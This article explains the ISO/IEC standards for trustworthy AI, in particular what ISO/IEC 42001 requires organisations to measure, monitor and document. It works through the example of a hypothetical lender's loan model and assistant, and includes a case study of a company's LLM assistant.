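# ISO standards for trustworthy AI: how they treat the measurement and documentation of system behaviour

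## What ISO standards are and which ones concern trustworthy AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish technical standards, which are written rules, definitions and test methods that companies, laboratories and governments share. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Familiar examples of their standards include the sizes of paper and freight containers.

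In recent years, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published several dozen documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Some cover how an organisation directs its work with AI. Others define properties such as robustness or describe how to measure them, and a few are for auditors who check whether organisations follow the other standards. The documents differ greatly in how much they require. An auditor can check a company against each clause of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but ISO/IEC TR 24368, an overview of ethical concerns, contains no requirements. Anyone who has to show how an AI system behaves, or judge whether someone else has shown it, needs to know which kind of document they are using before relying on it.

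### Who writes them

ISO and IEC work on information technology through a joint technical committee, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports that 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part, and that over 500 standards are in development. One of JTC 1's subcommittees, SC 42, handles AI and was created in 2017, according to ISO. It writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose products now contain AI. ANSI runs its secretariat.

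Part 1 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives each country one vote. Companies have no vote, but national bodies can nominate their staff as experts in the working groups. Outside organisations can join as liaisons. SC 42's category A liaisons include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Commission, UNESCO and MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. They may attend committee meetings, comment on drafts and propose new work, but they cannot vote. People affected by AI systems, such as borrowers and job applicants, can influence the text only through their national body or a liaison that comments on their behalf, and they may have no influence at all.

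### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a proposal, which must be approved by two thirds of the participating members who vote. Participating members are national bodies that have undertaken to work and vote on the committee's projects; other members only observe. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five must also nominate experts to do the drafting. The experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft for comment, normally for eight weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. The Directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft.

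The next stage is the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard (DIS). All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on it. It passes if two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second condition can be harder to meet. For example, if the only voters are 30 participating members and nine of them vote against, the draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but fails the second with 30% against.

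A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise a final draft, whose technical content can no longer be changed, goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. A project that has not reached this vote within 36 months lapses, unless the committee gets its one extension of up to a year.

A first edition also carries a "stability date" at most five years after publication, and before that date the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can extend the date by up to 12 years. The committee may revise a document earlier but does not have to, so a text from 2025 can remain unchanged until 2030, even if the AI systems people apply it to have changed considerably.

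Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which governs drafting, forbids committees to write legal or contractual requirements into a standard (ISO/IEC, 2021). It also states that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can create the obligation by referring to it. For example, a bank that buys a scoring system can make conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of purchase, which then binds the seller by contract. A legislator can require conformity across a whole market or, as the European Union does with harmonised standards, give a legal advantage to those who follow the standard.

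### How much a document demands

Once a company has accepted such an obligation, or has chosen to claim conformity, what it must do depends on small words in the standard. As an example, a hypothetical lender has trained a model that approves or refuses consumer loan applications. It also runs an assistant, built on an outside supplier's language model, that answers applicants' questions.

In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the wording is that an organisation "*shall* record" how often its loan model refuses people who would have repaid, a lender without that record cannot claim conformity. If the wording is "*should* record", the lender can take another course and still conform. "May" gives permission and "can" states a possibility. "Must", though the strongest of these words in everyday English, refers to an outside constraint, such as a law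 of the land or a law of nature, and not to a requirement of the document itself. A drafting guide on ANSI's website also lists the imperative, which standards use for actions to perform.

ISO/IEC define a requirement, which is expressed with "shall", as a set of objectively verifiable criteria, and a standard may include only requirements that can be verified. Phrases such as "sufficiently strong" are therefore not allowed, and a standard may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. Under this rule, "the system shall be fair" could not stand alone as a requirement for AI, but "the organisation shall document how it assessed fairness" could. When a committee cannot agree on a test, the drafting rules therefore favour requirements for records and procedures.

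Under the same rules, requirements should concern performance wherever possible, and tests on the finished product should replace rules about manufacture. A table standard should state what load the table has to bear, and leave the number and material of its legs to the maker. Yet ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard auditors certify against, concerns the organisation and how it works. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) offer a reason in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They argue that a standard for AI in general can require risk management, documentation and an evaluation of robustness, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnosis tool. They would leave the thresholds to sector-specific profiles built on the general standard.

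Bisconti and Galisai write about European standards, but their reasoning applies at least as well to ISO standards, which have to serve more countries. Even if a general standard should set no pass mark, one can still expect it to specify which errors to count, what sample to use and how to state uncertainty. They themselves want standards to require confidence intervals and a report of how much results vary between runs.

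Only part of a document's text has this force. The normative parts set out its scope and provisions. The informative parts, such as the introduction, the notes and many of the annexes, help readers understand or use the document and add nothing an auditor could enforce. Each annex has the word "normative" or "informative" in its heading.

ISO documents also differ by type. An International Standard (IS) has passed the full procedure. A technical specification (TS) covers a subject still under development, or one on which the committee could not get enough support for a standard. It skips the enquiry vote and needs a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot. It may contain requirements, and competing specifications on the same subject are allowed if none conflicts with an International Standard. A technical report (TR) needs only a simple majority and collects information, such as a survey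 or an account of the state of the art. It may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

An ISO document's type does not reliably show whether it contains requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment are full International Standards, but both offer only guidance. TS 42119-2, a lower-ranking technical specification, provides both requirements and guidance for testing AI systems. Only technical reports can be judged by their type, because they never contain requirements. ISO/IEC TR 24028, for example, is a survey, so a supplier cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it.

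### What ISO means by trustworthiness

TS 5723 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a general vocabulary for information technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". TR 24028 (ISO/IEC, 2020), an overview of trustworthiness in AI, had already used the same words. It defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself as affected.

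The lender's stakeholders include its shareholders, its loan officers, the financial supervisor and every applicant it turns down. Their expectations conflict. Shareholders want few defaults, but an applicant with a thin credit history wants a fair hearing, which costs money and may raise defaults. The definition gives no rule for ranking these expectations, so the lender has to choose whose count, and for what.

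The second half of the definition, verifiability, sets a firmer requirement. According to a note in TS 5723, verifying includes measuring and demonstrating by objective evidence. Under this definition, a lender that treats its applicants well but cannot show that it does so is not trustworthy. It is more troubling that a system can qualify as trustworthy by verifiably meeting low expectations.

Both documents add examples of the characteristics that may need verifying. TR 24028 lists twelve: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. TS 5723 lists the same twelve plus accuracy, controllability and robustness. Although TR 24028 doesn't list these three, its scope includes ways of assessing accuracy, and it discusses controllability and robustness.

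Neither list includes fairness or explainability, the first things many people would ask of a loan model. TR 24028 has separate sections on bias and explainability, so their omission from the lists hardly means they were judged unimportant. Each list is introduced with "for instance", so the lender can choose whether to add fairness. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adds it. The framework starts from the definition in TS 5723 and has eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Raza and colleagues had to find the measures elsewhere because, they observe, the ISO frameworks typically do not prescribe a unified set of metrics across language models, agents and multimodal systems.

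The same term can also have different meanings in the two documents. TR 24028 defines accountability as the property that lets someone trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. A log showing which version of the loan model refused which applicant would meet this definition. TS 5723 defines accountability as the state of being accountable, which relates to an allocated responsibility, and puts traceability in a note about systems. Another note, on governance, describes an obligation to answer for one's activities and disclose the results, which a log alone does not fulfil. If the lender reports on "accountability", it should state which document's definition it is using.

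Neither TR 24028 nor TS 5723 provides a scale for measuring trustworthiness. TR 24028 explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, and TS 5723 is a vocabulary, so the measures and tests have to come from other documents.

### The documents by the job they do

The table below groups the main documents by purpose. The "published" status of the SC 42 documents comes from *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page by the standards seller iTeh, which gave a total of 45 published documents in April 2026. ISO's page for the committee gives a total of 59, so a buyer should check there first for the current edition. TS 5723 comes from a working group directly under JTC 1. In July 2026, its catalogue entry, ISO (2022), listed it as published, with its periodic review closed. The status of the ISO/IEC 42007 draft comes from *International Standards on AI*, an October 2026 overview by the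 International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

| Job | Document | Type | Year | Status, December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | IS | 2023 | Published | Requirements and guidance for an AI management system |
| | ISO/IEC 23894 | IS | 2023 | Published | Guidance on managing AI risk |
| | ISO/IEC 38507 | IS | 2022 | Published | Guidance for boards on governing the use of AI |
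| | ISO/IEC 5338 | IS | 2023 | Published | Processes for the life cycle of an AI system |
| Defining properties | ISO/IEC 22989 | IS | 2022 | Published | Terms and concepts for AI |
| | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | TS | 2022 | Published, review closed | Definition of trustworthiness and its characteristics |
| | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | TR | 2020 | Published | Survey of threats to trustworthiness and of remedies |
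| | ISO/IEC 25059 | IS | 2023 | Published | Quality model: named characteristics for specifying and judging a system |
| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | TS | 2024 | Published | Framework for keeping automated systems controllable |
| Measuring | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | TS | 2022 | Published | Methods for measuring classification performance |
| | ISO/IEC TS 25058 | TS | 2024 | Published | Guidance on evaluating a system with a quality model |
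| | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | IS | 2024 | Published | Data quality model and measures |
| | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | TR | 2021 | Published | Description of ways to measure and assess bias |
| | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | TS | 2024 | Published | Techniques for reducing unwanted bias |
| | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | TR | 2021 | Published | Background on assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | IS | 2023 | Published | Methodology for proving robustness mathematically |
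| Testing | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | TS | 2025 | Published | Requirements and guidance for applying the general software-testing series to AI |
| | ISO/IEC TS 17847 | TS | – | Draft when last listed | Verification and validation analysis |
| | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | TR | 2024 | Published | Description of AI in and around safety functions |
| | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | TS | – | Not yet published in April 2026 | Planned successor work to TR 5469 |
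| Documenting | ISO/IEC 12792 | IS | 2025 | Published | Taxonomy of information about a system for different audiences |
| | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | TS | 2025 | Published | Approaches to explaining models and their outputs |
| Ethics and impact | ISO/IEC TR 24368 | TR | 2022 | Published | Overview of ethical and societal concerns |
| | ISO/IEC 42005 | IS | 2025 | Published | Guidance on assessing effects on individuals and societies |
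| Auditing | ISO/IEC 42006 | IS | 2025 | Published | Requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| | ISO/IEC 42007 | DIS | – | Draft, comments closed 3 November | Guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems |

The three unfinished documents are at different stages. ISO/IEC 42007 has been out for enquiry, and the committee now has to answer the comments and hold another vote if it makes technical changes. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* gives TS 17847 a date of October 2025 but still marks it as under development. Neither TS 17847 nor TS 22440 was in iTeh's catalogue in April 2026. A contract that refers to any of the three should name the draft and its date, because the text can still change.

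Second-hand descriptions of these standards deserve some caution. *ISO/IEC Standards and Design of an Artificial Intelligence System* (Simonetta and Paoletti, 2024) presents ISO/IEC 8183 as a standard on ethical and legal issues. The standard defines the stages of data processing in the life of an AI system, from acquisition to decommissioning, according to its published scope statement, which is free to read in any catalogue.

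ISO/IEC 5338 defines life cycle processes for building, running and improving AI systems based on machine learning or heuristics. It modifies two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and 12207 for software, and adds processes specific to AI. The older standards still apply to any part of the system that is ordinary software. The lender could therefore use 12207 for the web form on which people apply and 5338 for the loan model behind it. A process standard sets out the work to do over the model's life, but it does not set an acceptable error rate.

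Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protective function working when it should. TR 5469 covers three situations. In the first, the AI is part of the safety function, as when a vision model stops a press because a hand is too close. In the second, a conventional safety function, such as a light curtain around a robot arm, guards equipment that an AI controls. In the third, developers use AI to design a safety function that may not itself contain AI. For each situation, the report describes properties, risk factors and available methods. Manufacturers cannot claim conformity with TR 5469 because it is a technical report. TS 22440 could make such claims possible, since a technical specification may contain requirements.

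The lender can ignore both. TR 24028 uses the customary safety definition of harm, which is injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Unjustly refusing someone a loan may do them lasting damage, but it is not harm in that sense, so the lender has to look for it under bias and impact.

### How to choose

Few organisations need every standard in the table, and few would want to pay for them all. ISO charges 196 Swiss francs for TR 24028 alone (ISO, 2020). An organisation can sensibly start with the standards that fit its role and the claim it wants to be able to defend.

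The evidence an organisation can gather about an AI system depends on its role. A developer holds the training data, so it can measure the data's quality and test the model before release. A company that only uses a system it bought can test the outputs and ask the supplier for other evidence, using a taxonomy such as ISO/IEC 12792 as a list of what to request. Certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 42006, and ISO/IEC 38507 covers the duties of boards of directors.

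The relevant group in the table depends on the claim being made. "We direct our work with AI systematically" is a claim about an organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 supports it. "Our model refuses equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate" is a claim about a system, and no management standard can establish it, just as excellent test results do not show that a company is well run. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. The choice of document also depends on who has to be convinced. If they want an external certificate, the organisation needs a document that contains requirements. If a customer or the organisation's own risk committee is asking, guidance or even a technical report can be enough, provided the organisation records which methods it took from it.

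The lender develops the loan model and depends on a supplier for the assistant, but applicants will hold the lender responsible for what the assistant tells them. The lender wants to make four claims.

First, the lender wants an outside auditor to confirm that it manages its AI work properly. The standard to use for this is ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on risk. The lender should also know about ISO/IEC 42006, at least so it can ask the auditor about it.

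The lender also wants to say that its loan model is accurate and does not disadvantage any group. It takes the vocabulary of characteristics from ISO/IEC 25059 and the methods for measuring classification performance from TS 4213, since approving or refusing a loan is a classification. ISO/IEC 5259-2 covers data quality, TR 24027 covers ways of measuring bias, and TS 42119-2 covers how to organise the tests. If the measurements show a disparity, TS 12791 describes techniques for reducing it. The mathematical proofs in ISO/IEC 24029-2 are for neural networks, so the lender can skip them if it uses another kind of model.

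The other two claims are that applicants and supervisors can find out how the system works and that the lender has considered how its decisions affect people. ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254 are relevant to the first of these. For the second, ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the effects, and TR 24368 is useful background for whoever carries out the assessment.

The assistant is harder to test with these standards. TS 4213 was written for classifiers, but the assistant answers in free text. None of the published SC 42 documents in iTeh's April catalogue has a scope devoted to language models or AI agents. The lender can use the general characteristics of ISO/IEC 25059 and the risk-based approach of TS 42119-2, but it will have to design most of the tests itself or take them from outside ISO.

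The lender will also have to set its own limits for both systems. SC 42 has a liaison with ISO's committee on financial services, but nothing in the table is specific to lending. The acceptable number of wrongful refusals depends on the lender, its supervisor and the law.

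## What ISO/IEC 42001 makes an organisation measure and record

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the requirements the lender has to meet for its outside audit. Annex A lists 38 controls, and Annex B gives advice on carrying them out. ISO sells the document, but India has adopted it without changes, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) prints the whole text.

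Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation chooses its own measures and targets, then has to keep records and act on what it finds. None of the clauses sets a measure that every organisation has to use or a score that an AI system has to reach. How much a conforming lender knows about its loan model therefore depends largely on the measures and targets it chose.

### Performance, measurement and monitoring

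ISO/IEC 42001 defines performance as a "measurable result". According to notes to the definition, findings can be quantitative or qualitative, and performance covers both what an organisation achieves by using AI systems and what its management system achieves. For the lender, performance includes the share of creditworthy applicants whom the loan model refuses and a loan officer's written judgement that the assistant explains refusals clearly. It also includes the share of staff who have finished their AI training, although that figure doesn't measure how the model treats applicants.

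Readers have to work out from context which kind of result a clause concerns. This matters most in clause 9.1, which requires the organisation to evaluate "the performance and the effectiveness of the AI management system". Read literally, this requirement covers the management system, not the loan model. A lender that sends its board figures on training and audits under the title "AI performance" is using the word "performance" correctly, so the board should check which kind of results it has been given.

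Measurement is the process of determining a value. Monitoring means determining the status of a system, process or activity, which may involve only watching it. An employee who reads some of an AI assistant's conversations every week is monitoring it, and one who counts the wrong answers in them is also measuring it.

### Scope, roles and risk

Under clause 4 the organisation has to consider what its AI systems are for and determine its role with respect to each. The lender develops and uses the loan model. It is a customer of the assistant's supplier and also provides the assistant to applicants, who are "AI subjects" in the standard's list of roles. The lender then has to determine who its relevant interested parties are, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address. It can record that applicants want a reason for every refusal but decide not to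 address this in the management system, unless the law requires it to give reasons.

The organisation also has to set the boundaries of the management system in writing. It must consider the issues and requirements it has found, but the clause does not require it to include every AI system. A lender could include the loan model and leave out the assistant, so anyone who relies on the lender's conformity should read the scope first.

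Clause 6.1 covers risk, which the standard defines as the "effect of uncertainty" and can be positive or negative. The organisation first sets criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then defines an assessment process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The process has to identify risks that help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives, analyse their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood where applicable, and determine a level for each risk. The organisation compares these levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

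Suppose the lender identifies the risk that its model refuses people with short credit histories who would repay. The consequences are lost interest for the lender and, for some applicants, a much more expensive loan elsewhere. If the risk exceeds the lender's criteria, the lender has to choose a treatment, perhaps a manual review of such refusals. Designated management has to approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. The lender keeps records of the process and the results, and repeats the assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

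The risk assessment covers risks to the organisation's objectives, so a lender without a fairness objective might not look for unfairness. The standard partly guards against this by also requiring the organisation to assess how its AI systems affect people and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessment.

A note in clause 6.1.1 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on risk, but an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), builds on ISO 31000, the general guidelines for managing risk, and follows its clause order. It adds no AI-specific advice on several of ISO 31000's general principles, such as integrating risk management into the organisation's activities and customising it to the context.

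The additions on involving stakeholders are more useful. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse internal and external groups, and notes that stakeholders can help to define fairness criteria, identify bias and point out where human oversight is needed. The lender could ask a consumer organisation what refusal rate it would consider fair before setting a limit. Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the lender to determine what interested parties require, but does not oblige it to talk to them.

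The guidance also treats AI risk management as especially subject to change, because some systems keep learning in use and because the law and customers' expectations shift. It warns that some other standards, particularly those on safety, use "risk" to mean only possible harm. A lender whose departments use both this meaning and the guidance's broader one should probably settle on one before comparing their risk registers.

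### How the controls in Annex A work

According to the opening paragraph of Annex A, organisations do not have to use all of its controls, even though the controls use the word "shall". The annex is a reference list against which an organisation checks the controls it has already chosen.

The organisation first decides how to treat each risk and determines all the controls this requires. It then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one, and adds its own controls if the annex has nothing suitable. It records the result in the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. The organisation may exclude a control if the risk assessment did not show it to be necessary, or if no outside requirement calls for it.

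The lender's statement includes control A.6.2.4 on verification and validation for the loan model, because one badly calibrated release could lead the lender to wrongly refuse thousands of people. For the assistant, the lender includes A.10.3 on suppliers but excludes A.7.6 on data preparation, since the supplier trained the language model and the lender prepares no data for it. The lender also adds a control that is not in Annex A, requiring a loan officer to review every refusal of someone with less than two years of credit history.

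Annex B is harder to classify because its heading contains the word "normative", but almost all of its provisions use "should" or "can". In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, organisations may modify the advice or replace it with their own way of carrying out a control, and they do not have to explain in the statement of applicability which advice they followed.

A statement of applicability can be complete and consistent and still contain no control for a risk that the lender's risk assessment overlooked. Comparing the listed controls with Annex A may reveal the omission, because the annex includes controls on effects on individuals and on data quality, but the lender still decides whether those controls are necessary. An auditor who wants to test the statement should therefore start by checking the risk assessment for missing risks.

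### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Two of the controls directly concern how an AI system behaves. A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document "verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for their use. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. The word "measures" here covers testing methods, the choice of test data and release criteria, so its meaning is broader than a variable with a value.

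The control does not require the system to pass, and the advice to evaluate the system against the documented criteria is in Annex B. Control A.6.2.5 goes further and requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", though what is appropriate depends on the organisation.

Annex B gives sensible advice on the criteria, which can include acceptable error rates, stricter limits for more demanding uses, and a way to evaluate whether people subject to a decision can adequately interpret the system's output. The organisation should also document factors that would excuse a poor result, such as background noise in speech recognition. If a system cannot meet its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies. It may reconsider the performance requirements themselves, so it could respond to a failed test by relaxing them, although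 it should also address the effects on people.

A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define and document what the system needs to keep running. It says that "at the minimum, this should include" system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The wording is ambiguous, because "at the minimum" suggests a requirement but "should" only recommends. Even so, few auditors are likely to accept a live loan model without monitoring.

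Annex B explains why monitoring matters even for a model that does not learn in use. The people who apply for loans, or the link between their circumstances and repayment, can change after training, and the model's error rate changes with them. The organisation should choose criteria that suit the task, identify the relevant metrics and how they depend on each other, and consider acceptable values for each. Annex B gives the example of the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive results that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. An organisation that chooses F1 can then set the value it expects the system to meet. The annex does not suggest a value but recommends considering how non-AI processes perform, so the lender could compare its model with the loan officers who made the decisions before.

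The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a crosswalk between its voluntary AI risk framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk matches NIST's item on monitoring a system's behaviour in production with clause 9.1 and with Annex B's advice on monitoring and event logs. It matches NIST's item on evaluating fairness and bias only with the advice on assessing effects on individuals and societies, not with the advice on testing. A lender that leaves fairness to its impact assessment may therefore describe possible unfairness without measuring it.

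The crosswalk also shows that matched items can carry different duties. Under one NIST item, organisations should document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. NIST pairs this item with clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2, neither of which requires such a record. The lender would still benefit from keeping one.

### Objectives and records

Clause 6.2 requires the organisation to set AI objectives at relevant functions and levels. The objectives must be consistent with its AI policy, take applicable requirements into account and be "measurable (if practicable)". The organisation must monitor and communicate them, update them as appropriate and keep them as documented information. It must also plan what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results.

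"We use AI fairly" is a poor objective because nobody can tell when the lender has missed it. A better one is "The refusal rates of equally creditworthy men and women differ by no more than two percentage points." The words "if practicable" leave room for objectives that are hard to quantify, such as respectful treatment by the assistant, but they also give a reluctant organisation an excuse not to measure. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, robustness, privacy and safety, but it is informative, so the lender can leave any of them out.

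Clause 7.5 sets ordinary record-keeping rules. Each document needs identification, such as a title, date or author, and someone has to review and approve it. The organisation has to protect documents from loss and improper use, keep them available to those who need them, and manage versions, storage and disposal. The amount of documentation can vary with the organisation's size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its staff. For the lender, version control is probably the most valuable of these duties, because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which version of the model produced it.

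### Measuring, auditing and correcting

Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods will ensure valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse and evaluate the results. It also requires documented evidence of the results. The clause does not specify a target or a responsible person, so the organisation has to take those from its objectives and its allocation of roles.

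Practitioners read more into clause 9 than it states. Sajewski (2024), in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, an article for the audit firm Schellman, says the clause requires organisations to measure key performance indicators. Sajewski suggests data on whether the system behaves as expected, how it compares with human ability and how satisfied customers are. This is good advice, but the clause doesn't include the phrase "key performance indicators" or any of these examples.

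Internal auditors then check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has put it into effect. The organisation has to choose auditors who can be objective and impartial. Sajewski recommends a qualified outsider or employees who do not run the management system. Top management has to review the system at planned intervals, and the review has to include trends in measurement results, audit results and nonconformities. For example, management needs refusal rates from more than one year to see whether they are rising.

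A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. When one occurs, clause 10.2 requires the organisation to correct it where applicable, deal with the consequences, find the causes and check for similar problems elsewhere. The organisation must also review whether its corrective action worked, and record both the problem and the result. If a faulty update made the loan model wrongly refuse 300 people, the lender would have to deal with the consequences for those applicants and find out why its release tests missed the fault, as well as restoring the old version.

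It is less clear whether a missed target is a nonconformity. The standard defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", so a limit that the lender wrote into the model's specification seems to qualify. But an objective is a "result to be achieved", and missing one may call only for a new plan. The lender should state in advance which of its limits trigger corrective action, before it has a reason to prefer one reading.

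### A measurement plan for the lender

A short plan under clause 9.1 could look like this. The details are invented, and the "who" column goes beyond what the clause requires.

| What | How | When | Who | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants refused | Lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse and count who repays | Draw the sample monthly; analyse loans after a year | Head of credit risk | Sampling method, results, model version |
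| Gap in refusal rates between equally creditworthy men and women | Compare decisions within bands of similar credit risk | Measure monthly; analyse quarterly | Validation team, separate from the developers | Rates and group sizes |
| Change in the applicant population | Compare incomes and debts with the training data | Measure weekly; analyse monthly | Data science team | Monitoring log, decisions on retraining |
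| Wrong answers from the assistant | Two loan officers check 200 random conversations against the lending rules | Measure and analyse monthly | Head of customer service | Marked conversations, error count |
| Complaints about AI decisions | Count those answered within 15 days | Measure continuously; analyse quarterly | Compliance officer | Complaints register |

The last row measures the management system, and the others concern the AI systems or the data they receive. The first row is the most expensive, because the lender has to make a sample of loans that it expects to lose money on. Without that sample, it learns only whether the people it approved repay, and their default rate can be low even if the lender wrongly refused many others. Because the standard requires methods that ensure valid results, an auditor has good reason to ask about this.

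### Whether a lender with weak targets could conform

Suppose this lender aims to refuse no more than 20% of the applicants who would repay. A second lender sets its limit at 50%, has no objective for differences between men and women, analyses its results once a year, and documents all of this carefully. Unless a law or contract sets a stricter limit, I see nothing in clauses 4 to 10 that would by itself prevent the second lender from conforming.

 

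Clause 6.1 requires an organisation to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks but does not set the threshold. The second lender has to assess how wrongful refusals affect applicants, and its management can then accept the risk. The duty of continual improvement changes this little, because it concerns the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of the management system. Effectiveness means the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. A lender that plans for 50% and achieves 45% is doing well by that definition.

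The second lender could still fail an audit, because its objectives must be consistent with its AI policy. A target of 50% would be hard to reconcile with a policy that promises every applicant a fair decision, though a vaguer policy would avoid the problem. If both lenders treat their limits as requirements, the stricter one may record more nonconformities because its limits are harder to meet. An auditor or customer who counts nonconformities without looking at the limits could mistake the worse lender for the better one.

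There are good reasons to let each organisation set its own targets. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size and type, and Annex D lists example sectors such as health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. No single threshold could suit them all, as Bisconti and Galisai argue of general standards. A fixed threshold would also become outdated as systems improve, and organisations that could do better might stop once they reached it.

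The case against letting organisations set their own risk limits is that they profit from lax ones. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contract or law to define what counts as high or unacceptable risk. In Dhiman's example of a credit-scoring system in the EU, the standard provides the organisational structure and the AI Act imposes the binding obligations. This works where a suitable law exists, but without one, a lender's compliance with its own plan gives applicants little protection.

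This problem is worse because no clause requires the organisation to publish its targets or results, and it has to make its AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". Letting organisations choose their own targets seems justified in a standard for every sector, but letting them keep those targets private is much harder to defend. A requirement to disclose the target, the reasons for it and the performance of the process that the AI replaced would work in any sector and would let applicants, customers and supervisors tell the two lenders apart.

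### What one company measured

The logistics company TVS Supply Chain Solutions is an example of how the freedom to choose measures can work in practice. In *TVS Sidekick*, Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe how its UK business built an assistant on large language models and began to set up a management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Employees ask the assistant, Sidekick, questions in Microsoft Teams. It searches company documents and code for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Some of the researchers work for the company, and the management system they describe was still unfinished and uncertified.

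The company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management. It mapped the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to these and identified three areas that needed the most work: AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continual improvement. Leadership, roles, objectives, training and documentation were not among the focus areas. Because ISO's management standards share a clause structure, a company that already controls its documents for information security can extend the same procedure to AI, but its existing systems will not cover how to measure a language model.

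For Sidekick, the company chose three usage indicators: the number of messages and unique users, the average response time, and the average number of messages per session. It also tracked use by department, job title, individual user and type of question. Users sent more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025 and more than 250 in May and June. Conversations rarely averaged more than five questions, and the average response time rose to 46 seconds on some dates. The most active users sent between 46 and 253 queries each, while occasional users averaged fewer than 20.

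Reyero Lobo and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign of continued use, though the lower volume in the later months could also mean that some employees had lost interest. None of the indicators measures whether Sidekick's answers are correct. A wrong answer counts as a message just as a right one does, and may raise engagement if the user has to ask again. The researchers present the indicators as a starting point for measures of performance and safety, and mention channels for reporting quality or safety incidents as a possible next step.

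The company learned more about quality from interviews with 24 IT staff in March and April 2025. Sixteen valued the assistant's ability to find company information, and ten mentioned its help with business logic. Thirteen said that it gave too little technical detail, a particular problem for developers working with a poorly documented older programming language. Eight raised concerns, including job security, distrust of AI tools and the disclosure of clients' information. The standard's definition of performance allows qualitative findings like these, which revealed a weakness that the usage figures could not. But the interviewees all came from one department, and their opinions cannot establish how often Sidekick is wrong. Measuring that would require checking a sample of its answers against the documents, as the lender plans to do with its 200 conversations a month.

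## Turning a property of an AI system into a measure

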